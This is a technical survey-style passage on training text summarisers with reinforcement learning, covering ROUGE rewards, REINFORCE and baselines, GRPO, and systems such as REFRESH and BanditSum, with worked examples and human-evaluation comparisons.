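# Reinforcement learning for text summarisation: from ROUGE rewards to learned reward models

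## Summarisation as a task with a reward

Automatic text summarisation turns a document into a shorter text that keeps the main information. An extractive summariser copies passages from the document, usually whole sentences, while an abstractive summariser writes the summary in new words, as a person normally would. Copying is easier, and it ensures a baseline level of grammar and accuracy because somebody already wrote those sentences properly. But only an abstractive system can paraphrase, generalise and use background knowledge, as See, Liu and Manning argued in *Get To The Point* (2017). Most research was still extractive until neural networks that could both read and write text made abstractive summarisation practical.

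Since about 2015, researchers have also trained summarisers by reinforcement learning. The summariser produces a summary, a reward function gives it a score, and training makes high-scoring summaries more likely. The score can be any number, such as a count of words shared with a human-written summary or the output of a second neural network trained on people's opinions. The quality of the resulting summaries depends largely on whether higher scores go with summaries that people judge better, and whether they still do after the system has made hundreds of thousands of attempts to raise its score.

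### News highlights and Reddit posts

Most of the research relies on two datasets, and both recycle text that people wrote for some other purpose.

The first dataset is CNN/DailyMail. In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) collected about 93,000 articles from CNN and 220,000 from the Daily Mail to build a reading test for machines. Both websites printed a few bullet points alongside each article, and Hermann and colleagues blanked out one name at a time in these bullets to make roughly a million fill-in-the-gap questions. Summarisation researchers later dropped the questions and typically joined an article's bullets end to end to form its summary, as *Newsroom* (2018), a paper introducing a rival dataset, describes. The version that See and colleagues used has 287,226 article–summary pairs for training, 13,368 for validation and 11,490 for testing.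 An average article has 781 tokens (words and punctuation marks) in 39 sentences, and an average summary has 56 tokens in three or four sentences. Some other groups replaced every name with a code, which makes their scores hard to compare with everyone else's.

Accounts differ on how much the bullets copy from the articles. Hermann and colleagues called them abstractive, while *Newsroom* reports a strong bias towards extraction. See and colleagues found that the reference summaries repeat a whole article sentence only 1.3% of the time. An example in *Ranking Sentences for Extractive Summarization with Reinforcement Learning* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) shows that these findings are more compatible than they seem. In a CNN story about a mosquito-borne virus reaching North Carolina, one of the three highlights is the first half of an article sentence, cut off at a comma, and another is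 a full sentence without its opening "The". An exact-match count misses both, yet a system that copied the right sentences would produce a summary very close to the highlights.

The second dataset is TL;DR, named after the internet abbreviation for "too long; didn't read". Reddit users often end a long post with a one- or two-sentence summary, and the dataset pairs about three million posts with these summaries. In the OpenAI paper *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues removed duplicates and kept only posts from forums that a general reader could follow, with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). That left 123,169 posts, about two thirds of them on relationships. The researchers preferred Reddit to the news data mainly because very simple extractive methods do well on news but poorly on Reddit posts.

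The best known of those simple methods is lead-3, which outputs the first three sentences of the article. It needs no training, yet for years elaborate neural systems struggled to beat it, at least on the field's standard metric.

### ROUGE

ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004, scores a summary by how much it has in common with a human-written reference summary. Of its three standard versions, ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

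For ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2, write $c_S(g)$ for the number of times a word or word pair $g$ occurs in the summary and $c_R(g)$ for the number of times it occurs in the reference. The number of matches is

$$M = \sum_g \min\big(c_S(g),\, c_R(g)\big),$$

and because of the minimum, repeating a word earns nothing extra. Three figures follow from it:

$$\text{precision } P = \frac{M}{\sum_g c_S(g)}, \qquad \text{recall } R = \frac{M}{\sum_g c_R(g)}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

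Precision drops when the summary contains material missing from the reference, and recall drops when the summary leaves out reference material. $F_1$ is high only when precision and recall are both high. ROUGE-L replaces $M$ with the length of the longest common subsequence, which is divided by the summary's word count for precision and by the reference's word count for recall. Papers usually report $F_1$ multiplied by 100.

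Take the reference "police arrested the suspect on Monday" and four candidate summaries.

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the suspect arrested police on Monday (false) | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| officers detained the man on Monday (true) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| police arrested the suspect (true, no day) | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| officers made an arrest on Monday (true, vaguer) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

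The false sentence contains exactly the six words of the reference, so its ROUGE-1 is perfect. Two of its five word pairs match ("the suspect" and "on Monday"), which gives 0.4. The longest common sequence is "the suspect on Monday", four words out of six, or 0.67. The accurate paraphrase in the second row shares only "the", "on" and "Monday" with the reference. It has one matching pair and a common sequence of three words, so it scores well below the false sentence, which reverses who arrested whom. In these two rows precision, recall and $F_1$ are equal because the candidates are as long as the reference. They differ in the third row, where every word of "police arrested the suspect" is in the reference, so precision is 1, but recall is only 4/6, and $F_1$ for single words is 0.8.

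I chose these sentences to make the point, of course, and real summaries are longer.

However, See and colleagues found the same weakness in the actual news data. "Smugglers profit from desperate migrants" would be a good summary of a CNN investigation into people-smuggling, but its ROUGE score is zero because it shares no words with the published highlight.

Lead-3, the baseline that copies an article's first three sentences, scored 40.34 on ROUGE-1, 17.70 on ROUGE-2 and 36.57 on ROUGE-L on See and colleagues' test set, while their best abstractive model scored 39.53, 17.28 and 36.38. The best earlier extractive system was tested on a version of the data with names replaced by codes. It beat lead-3 by less than half a point on ROUGE-1 (39.6 against 39.2) and scored slightly lower on ROUGE-L. See and colleagues offered two reasons for lead-3's strength. The first is that journalists put the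 important facts at the start of an article, and their model scored higher when given only the first 400 tokens than when given 800. The second is that there are many reasonable ways to choose and word three or four highlights from a 39-sentence article, but ROUGE compares a summary with just one of them. On average, the safest strategy is therefore to take early content and keep its original phrasing.

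Stiennon and colleagues had paid labelers rate summaries from 1 to 7, and lead-3 averaged 6.23 against 5.54 for the reference summaries. Part of the gap is due to length, since lead-3 ran to 475 characters and the references to 314, but a statistical correction for length still left lead-3 slightly ahead, at 5.68. The researchers then reviewed 143 of these judgements. In 20 of them the labeler had rated lead-3 higher by three points or more, and the researchers found the reasons sound. Thirteen of those 20 references left out a key point, often because the editor wrote the bullets for someone who had already read the headline, which the dataset does not include. Ten contained information that appears nowhere in the article. A system trained to match the CNN/DailyMail highlights is therefore learning to produce summaries that readers rate below the first three sentences of the story.

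### Learning by imitation

The usual first step in training a neural summariser is supervised learning on reference summaries. Let $x$ be the document, $y^*_1, \dots, y^*_T$ the words of its reference summary, and $\theta$ the adjustable parameters of the network. Training minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta\big(y^*_t \mid y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{t-1},\, x\big),$$

which amounts to raising the probability of each reference word, given the document and the reference words before it. A supervised model in this sense is an imitator, and the method has two well-known faults.

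One mismatch is in the preceding words the model is given. During training they always come from the reference, but when the finished model writes a summary they are its own, and some of them will be wrong. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, named this mismatch exposure bias. Training exposes the model only to correct beginnings, so it gets no practice in continuing from a flawed one, and errors accumulate as the text goes on. Ranzato and colleagues explain why it is unsatisfactory to feed the model some of its own words during training while keeping the reference as the target. Suppose the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk". The fifth reference word is "walk", so training pushes the model to write "walk" a second time.

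The loss also treats all departures from the reference alike. In the arrest example, suppose the model has written "police" and gives the next reference word, "arrested", a probability of 0.3. The loss for that word is $-\ln 0.3$, about 1.2, whether the remaining probability is on "detained" or "released". Stiennon and colleagues object that maximum likelihood does not distinguish making up a fact from choosing a different synonym. In See and colleagues' experiments, one wrong word from a plain supervised model changed the meaning of a summary. The article reported that Nigeria's new administration was confident it could "thwart" criminals. The model wrote "destabilize" in place of the rarer "thwart", and in its summary the administration was confident of destabilising the country's economy. A model trained this way also learns to imitate the poor reference summaries, as Stiennon and colleagues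 add, and these are not rare in the news data.

### Policy, action, episode, reward

Reinforcement learning changes the training objective. Ranzato and colleagues described word-by-word text generation in reinforcement learning terms. The summariser is a policy, a probability distribution over the summaries it could produce for a document. Each action is the choice of the next word. An episode is the writing of one summary, which ends when the model emits a special end marker or reaches a length limit. The model receives the reward only at the end, as a single number for the whole summary. In an extractive system, an action is the choice of a sentence, as in REFRESH, which Narayan and colleagues trained with the mean of the three ROUGE $F_1$ scores as its reward.

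The exposure bias goes away because the model now trains on text it produced itself. The reward determines how much of the second fault remains. A reward that separates "detained" from "released" would fix it, but ROUGE gives both the same score because neither word is in the reference.

The aim is to maximise the expected reward,

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y),$$

where the sum runs over every possible summary $y$. The difficulty is that ordinary neural-network training needs a derivative, and ROUGE is a count of matching words. A tiny change in the parameters leaves the count for any given summary exactly where it was. An algorithm called REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, gets round this in a few lines. The parameters appear only in the probabilities, so

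$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_y r(y)\, \nabla p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$, and substituting this yields

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[\, r(y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big].$$

In the last expression, called the policy gradient, the reward appears only as a multiplier. We don't have to differentiate it or know how it is computed, so the same algorithm works whether the reward comes from word counts, a neural network or human opinion. The expression is an average over the policy's own summaries, so we can estimate it by sampling. Ranzato et al. and Narayan et al. both sample one summary per document, compute its reward, and move the parameters in the direction that makes that summary more likely, by an amount proportional to the reward.

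The log-probability of a summary is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, and the same reward multiplies every term. If a twenty-word summary contains one invented name, all twenty words get the same credit or blame. *A Brief Overview* (2026), a survey of training methods for language models, lists this as a limitation of current algorithms. Training can distinguish the wrong name from the words around it only over many samples.

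The other problem is the number of possible summaries. There are 9,139 ways to pick three sentences out of 39, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words gives $10^{40}$ possible strings of ten words. Nearly all of these are gibberish, so a policy that starts at random will almost never produce one with a useful reward. Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain REINFORCE to converge in a reasonable time from such a start. Reinforcement learning for written summaries therefore generally begins from a supervised model, whose samples are at least recognisable as summaries.

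### Why the reward needs a baseline

Because ROUGE is never negative, the rule above makes every sampled summary with any overlap with the reference more likely, including bad ones. Better summaries get a bigger push, and the probabilities still move the right way on average, but single steps are very noisy.

The cure is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward and use $r(y) - b$, often called the advantage. A summary that scores above the baseline becomes more likely and one that scores below it becomes less likely. The subtraction does not distort the average direction, because

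$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[\, b\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big] = b \sum_y \nabla p_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities sum to 1 for any parameters, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The argument works as long as $b$ does not depend on the choice whose probability is being adjusted.

To see the effect in a small example, suppose a policy can produce only two summaries of the arrest report: the false "the suspect arrested police on Monday" and the true "officers detained the man on Monday". The policy has one adjustable score for each summary and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. The scores start equal, so each summary has probability 0.5. The reward is mean ROUGE, which is 0.689 for the false sentence and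 0.400 for the true one. The gradient of the sampled summary's log-probability is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ with respect to its own score and $-0.5$ with respect to the other. The step size is 1.

Without a baseline, whichever sentence the policy samples becomes more likely. If it samples the false sentence, that sentence's score rises by $0.689 \times 0.5 = 0.345$, the true sentence's score falls by the same amount, and the false sentence's probability rises from 50% to 67%. If it samples the true sentence, that sentence's score rises by 0.2 and its probability rises to 60%. The false sentence's score rises by 0.072 on average, but the change in a single step is 0.27 above or below that average.

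Subtracting the mean reward, 0.5445, gives the false sentence an advantage of $+0.1445$ and the true sentence an advantage of $-0.1445$. Drawing the false sentence raises its score by 0.072. Drawing the true sentence lowers that sentence's score and raises the false one's, again by 0.072. Either draw therefore raises the probability of the false sentence to 53.6%. The average step is unchanged, and its variance is now zero. With more than two possible summaries, subtracting the mean generally reduces the variance but does not eliminate it. The algorithm is working correctly, but because the false sentence has the higher reward, every step moves the policy towards it. After enough steps, the policy will report almost every time that the suspect arrested the police.

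### Greedy outputs, value networks and groups

In practice nobody knows the policy's mean reward on a document, so a system has to estimate it or find a substitute.

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, borrowed a neat substitute from work on image captioning. For each article the model writes two summaries, one by sampling and one by taking the most probable word at every step, known as the greedy output. The greedy output's reward is the baseline. With $y^s$ for the sampled summary and $\hat{y}$ for the greedy one, the loss to minimise is

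$$L_{rl} = \big(r(\hat{y}) - r(y^s)\big) \sum_t \log p_\theta\big(y^s_t \mid y^s_1, \dots, y^s_{t-1},\, x\big).$$

Training makes a sampled summary more likely only if it earns a higher reward than the summary the model would have written by default. This requires generating one extra summary per article, but not training a second network.

The other traditional way to set the baseline is to train a second network to predict the reward. Ranzato and colleagues used a small linear predictor that takes the summariser's internal state after each word and estimates the reward to come, so the baseline changes as the summary is written. Larger systems use a full value network. Stiennon and colleagues' value network was as big as the summariser, up to 6.7 billion parameters. They used it with PPO, a later policy-gradient algorithm that limits the size of each update. They kept the two networks separate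 because updates to a shared one could damage the summariser early in training. In their comparison, separate networks reached higher rewards but used more memory.

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, avoids that cost. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced it as a cheaper alternative to PPO. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, and the baseline is the group's own mean reward. GRPO then also divides by the group's standard deviation:

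$$A_i = \frac{r(y_i) - \text{mean}\big(r(y_1), \dots, r(y_G)\big)}{\text{std}\big(r(y_1), \dots, r(y_G)\big)}.$$

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that removing the value network saves one of three full sets of model weights, leaving the current policy and the fixed reference model in memory. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) applies the method to groups of sampled summaries, with a reward that combines topic overlap and length.

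If the four candidates in the ROUGE table formed one group, their mean rewards of 0.69, 0.40, 0.78 and 0.29 would average 0.54, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The advantages would be $+0.73$ for the false sentence, $-0.69$ for "officers detained the man on Monday", $+1.20$ for "police arrested the suspect" and $-1.24$ for "officers made an arrest on Monday". The mean subtracted from each summary's reward includes that reward. Before division by the standard deviation, this multiplies the expected gradient by $(G-1)/G$ without changing its direction.

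The division has a larger effect, because it makes the advantages independent of the reward's scale. A group whose rewards run from 0.50 to 0.52 can produce updates as strong as one whose rewards run from 0.1 to 0.9. When summaries are nearly equal in quality and the small differences in reward are mostly noise, that noise produces a full-sized update. A group whose rewards are exactly equal contributes no gradient from the reward. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes this for problems with a pass-or-fail reward, where it happens whenever every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. Its remedy is to collect samples with non-zero advantages in a buffer and update only once there are enough. Exact ties should be less common with a graded score such as ROUGE. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) considers GRPO well suited to open-ended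 writing because it can learn from any numerical score, including one that places answers on a spectrum of quality.

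## REFRESH and other systems that select sentences to maximise ROUGE

Reinforcement learning first reached summarisation through systems that copy whole sentences, which have far fewer possible summaries to search through. Ryang and Abekawa (2012), in *Framework of Automatic Text Summarization Using Reinforcement Learning*, presented their system as the first of its kind. It summarised sets of ten news articles, adding one sentence at a time until it chose to stop. The reward came only at the end:

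$$r(S) = 0.9\sum_{i}\text{Rel}(x_i) \;-\; 0.1\sum_{i<j}\text{Sim}(x_i, x_j),$$

where the $x_i$ are the chosen sentences. Rel is high for a sentence that resembles the articles as a whole or stands near the top of one of them, and Sim is high for two sentences with similar vocabulary. A summary over the length limit earned $-1$. No human-written summary enters the formula.

Instead of using a policy gradient, the system learned to predict a finished summary's reward from features of the partial summary, and then added whichever sentence led to the highest prediction. It needed 300 practice summaries for each set of articles and started from scratch on the next.

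Because the reward is a simple formula, integer linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find the summary with the highest possible reward. A greedy method earned the least reward, and its summaries scored 30.6 on ROUGE-1. The reinforcement learner earned more reward but never reached the optimum, and its summaries scored 39.0. The optimal summaries scored only 34.7. Ryang and Abekawa suggested that their learner could not tell similar summaries apart, so it settled on a type of summary that did well on average instead of the one with the highest reward.

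Rioux, Hasan and Chali (2014), in *Fear the REAPER*, concluded that the reward was the problem. They replaced its similarity measure with ROUGE-style counts of shared word sequences, but still compared the summary with the source articles, not with a reference summary. Over ten runs, average ROUGE-2 rose from 9.5 to 11.1 and ROUGE-1 from 39.0 to 39.8. They also tried giving a reward after every added sentence, and ROUGE-1 dropped to 33.0. This version gave the whole partial summary's score as the reward at each step, so it rewarded a sentence chosen early again with every later addition.

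The arithmetic is easy to repair. Henß, Mieskes and Gurevych, in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Adaptive Single- and Multi-Document Summarization*, paid only the increase:

$$r_t = \text{ROUGE}(S_{t+1}) - \text{ROUGE}(S_t).$$

These increases add up to the ROUGE score of the finished summary. In practice, the system gave almost no weight to later sentences, because its discount factor of 0.01 cut the next sentence's gain to a hundredth of its value. Its more lasting changes were to compute ROUGE against human summaries and to train one policy for a whole dataset, so the system could summarise a new document without retraining.

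Henß and colleagues read their system's output and found that ROUGE penalised differences no reader would mind. A summary of the Wikipedia article on Superman covered the character and events in the stories, while the reference covered the character's real-world development. Both were valid, but they had little overlap. Another summary lost credit for "seven" where the reference had "7". They also found that the system picked much longer sentences than the references contained, which readers would mind. Only one of the three papers includes human ratings. Rioux and colleagues asked three people to rate four summaries, with no rival system for comparison.

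### How REFRESH scores sentences

REFRESH (Narayan et al., 2018) is a single neural network for all the news articles in CNN/DailyMail. Its first component, the sentence encoder, turns each sentence into a list of 350 numbers. It slides small pattern detectors along the sentence, 50 for each window width from one to seven words, and keeps each detector's strongest response. A detector can therefore pick up a name or an event anywhere in the sentence.

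The document encoder combines these lists into a representation of the whole article. It is a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward. It takes the sentences in reverse order so that the top of the article, which is especially important, comes last and is most recent in the memory.

A second recurrent network, the sentence extractor, then reads the article's sentences in order and gives each a probability of belonging in the summary. The probability depends on the sentence, the document representation and the labels of earlier sentences. The summary consists of the three most probable sentences for a CNN article and the top four for a Daily Mail article, in line with the average number of highlights per article on each site (2.6 and 4.2).

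REFRESH ranks sentences and selects the top few. No later step checks whether the selected sentences repeat each other, so only training can discourage redundancy.

### Which sentences to label as correct

Training a supervised extractor requires labels showing which sentences to copy, but the dataset contains only the highlights. Researchers had two ways of deriving these labels. One compares each sentence separately with the highlights and marks every sentence that matches closely enough. The other searches for the set of sentences that together get the highest ROUGE score, then labels those sentences 1 and the rest 0.

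Narayan and colleagues show what goes wrong with both on the CNN story about the mosquito-borne virus Chikungunya. Sentence-by-sentence labelling marks 12 of the article's 31 sentences as correct, and a network trained on such labels tends to produce long, repetitive summaries. The best-set method marks three: sentences 0, 11 and 13, counting from zero. Yet many other extracts score nearly as well. These are the top eight, by the mean of the three ROUGE $F_1$ scores:

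| Sentences in the extract | Mean ROUGE $F_1$ |
|---|---|
| 0, 11, 13 | 59.3 |
| 0, 13 | 57.5 |
| 11, 13 | 57.2 |
| 0, 1, 13 | 57.1 |
| 1, 13 | 56.6 |
| 3, 11, 13 | 55.0 |
| 13 | 54.5 |
| 0, 3, 13 | 54.2 |

Sentence 1 reports that this is the state's first case, which is part of the first highlight. It misses the highest-scoring set by about two points, so cross-entropy training (the supervised loss from the previous section, applied to labels instead of words) treats it the same as a passing quotation from an official.

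Predicting each sentence's own ROUGE score and taking the highest-scoring sentences can miss the best extracts. Sentence 3 scores 35.6 alone, second only to sentence 13 at 54.5, but it appears in none of the top five extracts. Narayan and colleagues give overlap between sentences as the general reason why sentences with high individual scores may not make a good summary together. Here the main problem is length. The first 12 words of sentence 3, on where the virus is found, are one of the highlights, but the next 34, on American officials' fears that the virus will spread, are mostly absent from the highlights and so lower precision.

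The same table shows a problem with the reward. Sentences 0, 3 and 13 together cover all three highlights, except for the detail that the case was the state's first, but that extract scores 54.2, slightly less than sentence 13 alone. A system that maximised the reward perfectly would choose the top extract, which omits one of the three facts the editor chose, where the virus is found. It would instead include sentence 11, "Other states have also reported cases of Chikungunya", which the editor left out. Sentence 11 has only eight words, and half of them match words in the highlights once ROUGE ignores word endings.

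### Training on a fixed list of good extracts

REFRESH uses the same mean ROUGE score as its reward, and Narayan and colleagues describe the training as REINFORCE. But a randomly initialised policy would mostly sample poor extracts, so they drew samples from another source instead of the policy.

Before training, REFRESH scores every sentence of an article against the highlights and keeps the ten best ($p = 10$). It forms every combination of these sentences up to the length limit, which gives 175 extracts for a CNN article and 385 for a Daily Mail article. It then computes the reward of each extract and stores the $k$ extracts with the highest rewards, with $k = 5$ for CNN and $k = 15$ for Daily Mail. During training, REFRESH samples extracts from this list rather than from its own policy.

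That is a bigger change than it looks. Write $q(y)$ for the probability of drawing extract $y$ from the list. The average update is then

$$\sum_y q(y)\, r(y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \;=\; \nabla \sum_y q(y)\, r(y) \log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Neither $q$ nor $r$ depends on the network's parameters, so the gradient can be moved outside the sum. This leaves an ordinary supervised objective in which each extract on the list is a correct answer weighted by its reward. In true REINFORCE, the gradient cannot be moved this way because the samples come from $p_\theta$, which changes during training.

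REFRESH and REINFORCE would behave differently if every extract had a reward of 1. REINFORCE's expected update would be zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't change the expected gradient. REFRESH would still learn to reproduce the extracts on its list, and would end up almost the same as it does now.

The Chikungunya article shows how close. Its list holds the first five extracts in the table. If training draws them equally often, and if we treat each sentence's label separately, the best probability for a sentence is its share of the total reward on the list. Sentence 13 is in all five extracts, so its target is 1. Sentence 0 is in three of them, and its target is

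$$\frac{59.3 + 57.5 + 57.1}{59.3 + 57.5 + 57.2 + 57.1 + 56.6} = 0.604.$$

The targets for sentences 11 and 1 are 0.405 and 0.395, and every other sentence gets 0. Counting appearances would have given 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4. ROUGE therefore affects the targets almost entirely by determining which extracts go on the list, and has little effect as a reward during training. Narayan and colleagues describe the procedure as cross-entropy training in their implementation details.

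With this approach, the network trains on good extracts from the first step and needs neither a supervised warm-up nor a baseline. Training involves no waiting for ROUGE calculations, and it took about 12 hours on one graphics processor. The graded targets also fix the labelling problem, since sentence 1 now gets partial credit. The researchers tried MIXER, which moves gradually from imitation to reinforcement, but it did worse than an existing extractor trained on best-set labels.

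REFRESH gives up training on its own output. If the network comes to assign a high probability to a bad combination of sentences, training never samples that combination or gives it a low reward. It can only lower the probability of each sentence that is missing from the listed extracts. Exposure bias also returns, because the extractor learns to label each sentence given earlier labels from good extracts, but in use the earlier labels are its own. A sentence that is weak alone but useful alongside others may also never reach the list. Sentence 11, which is part of the best extract, ranks only tenth of the 15 sentences whose scores the paper reports.

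REFRESH imitates extracts that a search has already found to score well on ROUGE, so it is weaker evidence than its name suggests about what happens when a system is trained to raise a reward.

### A small gain in ROUGE and a large one with readers

On the combined test set, REFRESH scored 40.0 on ROUGE-1, 18.2 on ROUGE-2 and 36.6 on ROUGE-L. The lead baseline, taking the first three sentences of a CNN article and the first four of a Daily Mail article, scored 39.6, 17.7 and 36.2. The baseline was slightly ahead on ROUGE-1 when *SummEval* (2020), a comparison of summarisation metrics, rescored many systems' outputs, all in the same way. Lead-3 then scored 39.9, 17.5 and 36.1, and REFRESH scored 39.7, 18.1 and 36.2.

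The gain was far larger over an earlier neural extractor by Cheng and Lapata, which was trained on sentence-by-sentence labels and scored only 35.5 on ROUGE-1. But the two systems also used different networks, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the improvement came from the reward.

Narayan and colleagues then asked five participants to read 20 articles, ten from each site, and rank four summaries of each for informativeness and fluency: the lead sentences, the output of See and colleagues' abstractive model, the REFRESH extract and the published highlights. Participants ranked the highlights first 39% of the time and REFRESH first 35% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. They ranked the abstractive model first 14% of the time and the lead sentences first 11% of the time.

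In a second study, the researchers wrote 71 factual questions from the highlights of the same 20 articles. Crowd workers tried to answer them after reading only one system's summary, and received half marks for partly correct answers. They scored 66.34% with REFRESH summaries, 36.33% with the lead sentences and 28.73% with the abstractive model's summaries.

A gain of less than half a ROUGE point therefore accompanied a near-doubling of the questions answered. Narayan and colleagues attribute this to the coarseness of ROUGE, which measures surface similarity, whereas the questions test whether the reader has learned what happened. In one of their examples, about a SkyWest flight that made an emergency landing, the lead summary and the REFRESH extract share their first two sentences. The third lead sentence is about getting the 75 passengers to Hartford on another aircraft. REFRESH instead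 selected a sentence about the Federal Aviation Administration's initial report of a pressurisation problem, and one of the three questions was about that report. Replacing one sentence changes a minority of the words but can determine whether a question is answerable.

However, the questions came from the highlights, and REFRESH, unlike the lead baseline, had learned from a few hundred thousand articles which sentences resemble the highlights. A high score in this test shows that a summary contains what the CNN or Daily Mail editor put in the highlights, which is close to what ROUGE is meant to measure. It isn't independent evidence that a reader needed those facts. The ranking study avoids this problem, because participants read the article and judged for themselves.

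Half of the 20 articles came from CNN, which supplies less than a tenth of the test set. REFRESH beat the lead sentences by 1.3 points of ROUGE-1 on CNN but by only 0.3 on the Daily Mail, so the human studies drew heavily on the source where it had the bigger advantage. The 71 questions were also not independent, because several were about the same article. If REFRESH happened to select the key sentence in a handful of articles, it would do better on several questions at once.

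The ranking study also calls for caution because its participants put the highlights well above the lead sentences, whereas Stiennon and colleagues' paid labelers later rated lead-3 above the highlights. The two studies used different instructions and slightly different baselines, and 20 articles are too few to tell which difference mattered. The small sample also makes the size of REFRESH's advantage uncertain, though luck alone is unlikely to explain why five people ranked it first or second 77% of the time. REFRESH later served as the ROUGE-trained comparison for a system whose reward came from human ratings.

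### BanditSum: sampling from the policy

Dong, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *BanditSum*, kept the REFRESH reward and restored the sampling. Their network gives every sentence an affinity between 0 and 1, and the policy draws three sentences one after another, each with a probability proportional to its affinity among those still left. With $N$ sentences, affinities $\pi$ that sum to $z$, and a small chance $\epsilon$ of picking at random, the probability of drawing sentences $i_1, i_2, i_3$ in that order is

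$$p_\theta(i_1, i_2, i_3 \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{3} \left( \frac{\epsilon}{N - j + 1} + \frac{(1-\epsilon)\, \pi_{i_j}}{z - \sum_{k<j} \pi_{i_k}} \right).$$

If a four-sentence document has affinities 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and we ignore $\epsilon$, the chance of drawing the first three sentences in order is $0.9/2.0 \times 0.6/1.1 \times 0.3/0.5$, or about 15%. This probability has an explicit formula, so the training program can differentiate its logarithm and apply REINFORCE exactly.

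BanditSum is named after the contextual bandit, a reinforcement learning problem in which each episode consists of a single choice, here the choice of a whole extract. For each article, the system draws 20 extracts and uses the greedy extract, made of the highest-affinity sentences, as the baseline. Training makes an extract less likely if it scores below the baseline, whereas REFRESH never makes a listed extract less likely. Without the baseline, scores were about two ROUGE points lower. The system needed no supervised warm-up, because choosing three sentences is a small enough problem to learn from a random start.

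Dong and colleagues also drew whole extracts to avoid a bias towards early sentences. Many earlier extractors had this bias because they went through the article from the top, accepting or rejecting each sentence in turn. To test the effect, they trained models from scratch on 50 articles whose best sentences came early and, separately, on 50 whose best sentences came late. BanditSum learned faster on both groups than RNES, a top-down extractor whose full version also had a reward for coherence. The advantage was clearest on the second group.

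On the full test set, BanditSum scored 41.5 on ROUGE-1, 18.7 on ROUGE-2 and 37.6 on ROUGE-L. Its ROUGE-1 score was 1.5 points higher than REFRESH's. *SummEval* found nearly the same figures. BanditSum took far longer to train, at about 25 hours for each pass through the data.

Human judges did not see BanditSum's improvement over REFRESH. Dong and colleagues asked four volunteers to compare the two systems' extracts for the 20 articles used in the REFRESH studies. The average overall rank, where 1 is best and 2 is worst, was 1.50 for BanditSum and 1.53 for REFRESH. BanditSum did better on avoiding redundancy (1.30 against 1.55) and REFRESH did better on coverage (1.34 against 1.58). Length probably explains some of this difference, because REFRESH extracts four sentences from a Daily Mail article and BanditSum extracts three. A difference of 0.03 in overall rank over 20 preferences cannot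 support the researchers' conclusion that using the true policy gradient improves overall quality.

The comparison with SummaRuNNer, a supervised extractor trained on best-set labels, was more convincing. BanditSum's average overall rank was 1.33 over 57 Daily Mail articles, which means that volunteers preferred it 38 times and SummaRuNNer 19 times. BanditSum's advantage was again mostly in avoiding redundancy, and SummaRuNNer was slightly ahead on coverage. The volunteers could see the reference summary, so they may have favoured whichever extract resembled it more.

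The human evaluations of REFRESH and BanditSum make ROUGE differences hard to interpret. REFRESH scored 0.4 points higher in ROUGE-1 than the lead sentences, and people strongly preferred its summaries. BanditSum scored 1.5 points higher than REFRESH, but people were evenly divided between the two systems on the same 20 articles.

### Choosing a sentence and then rewriting it

Sentence 3 of the Chikungunya article lost its place because an extractive system must take all 46 of its words or none. Chen and Bansal (2018) removed that restriction in *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting*. Their extractor picks sentences one at a time, and a second network, the abstractor, compresses and paraphrases each one. If the abstractor cuts a long sentence down to its useful half, the extractor is no longer penalised for the other half.

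Training starts with supervised learning for both networks. For each sentence of the reference summary, a program finds the article sentence that contains most of it, as measured by ROUGE-L recall. The extractor learns to pick these article sentences and the abstractor learns to turn each one into its partner in the reference. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the extractor only, while the abstractor stays frozen. The reward for the $t$-th choice is

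$$r_t = \text{ROUGE-L}_{F_1}\big(g(d_t),\, s_t\big),$$

where $d_t$ is the chosen sentence, $g(d_t)$ its rewritten form and $s_t$ the $t$-th sentence of the reference. Stopping is also an action, and its reward is the ROUGE-1 score of the complete summary. Any sentence beyond the number in the reference earns nothing, so the extractor learns from the rewards how many to take. A value network supplies the baseline.

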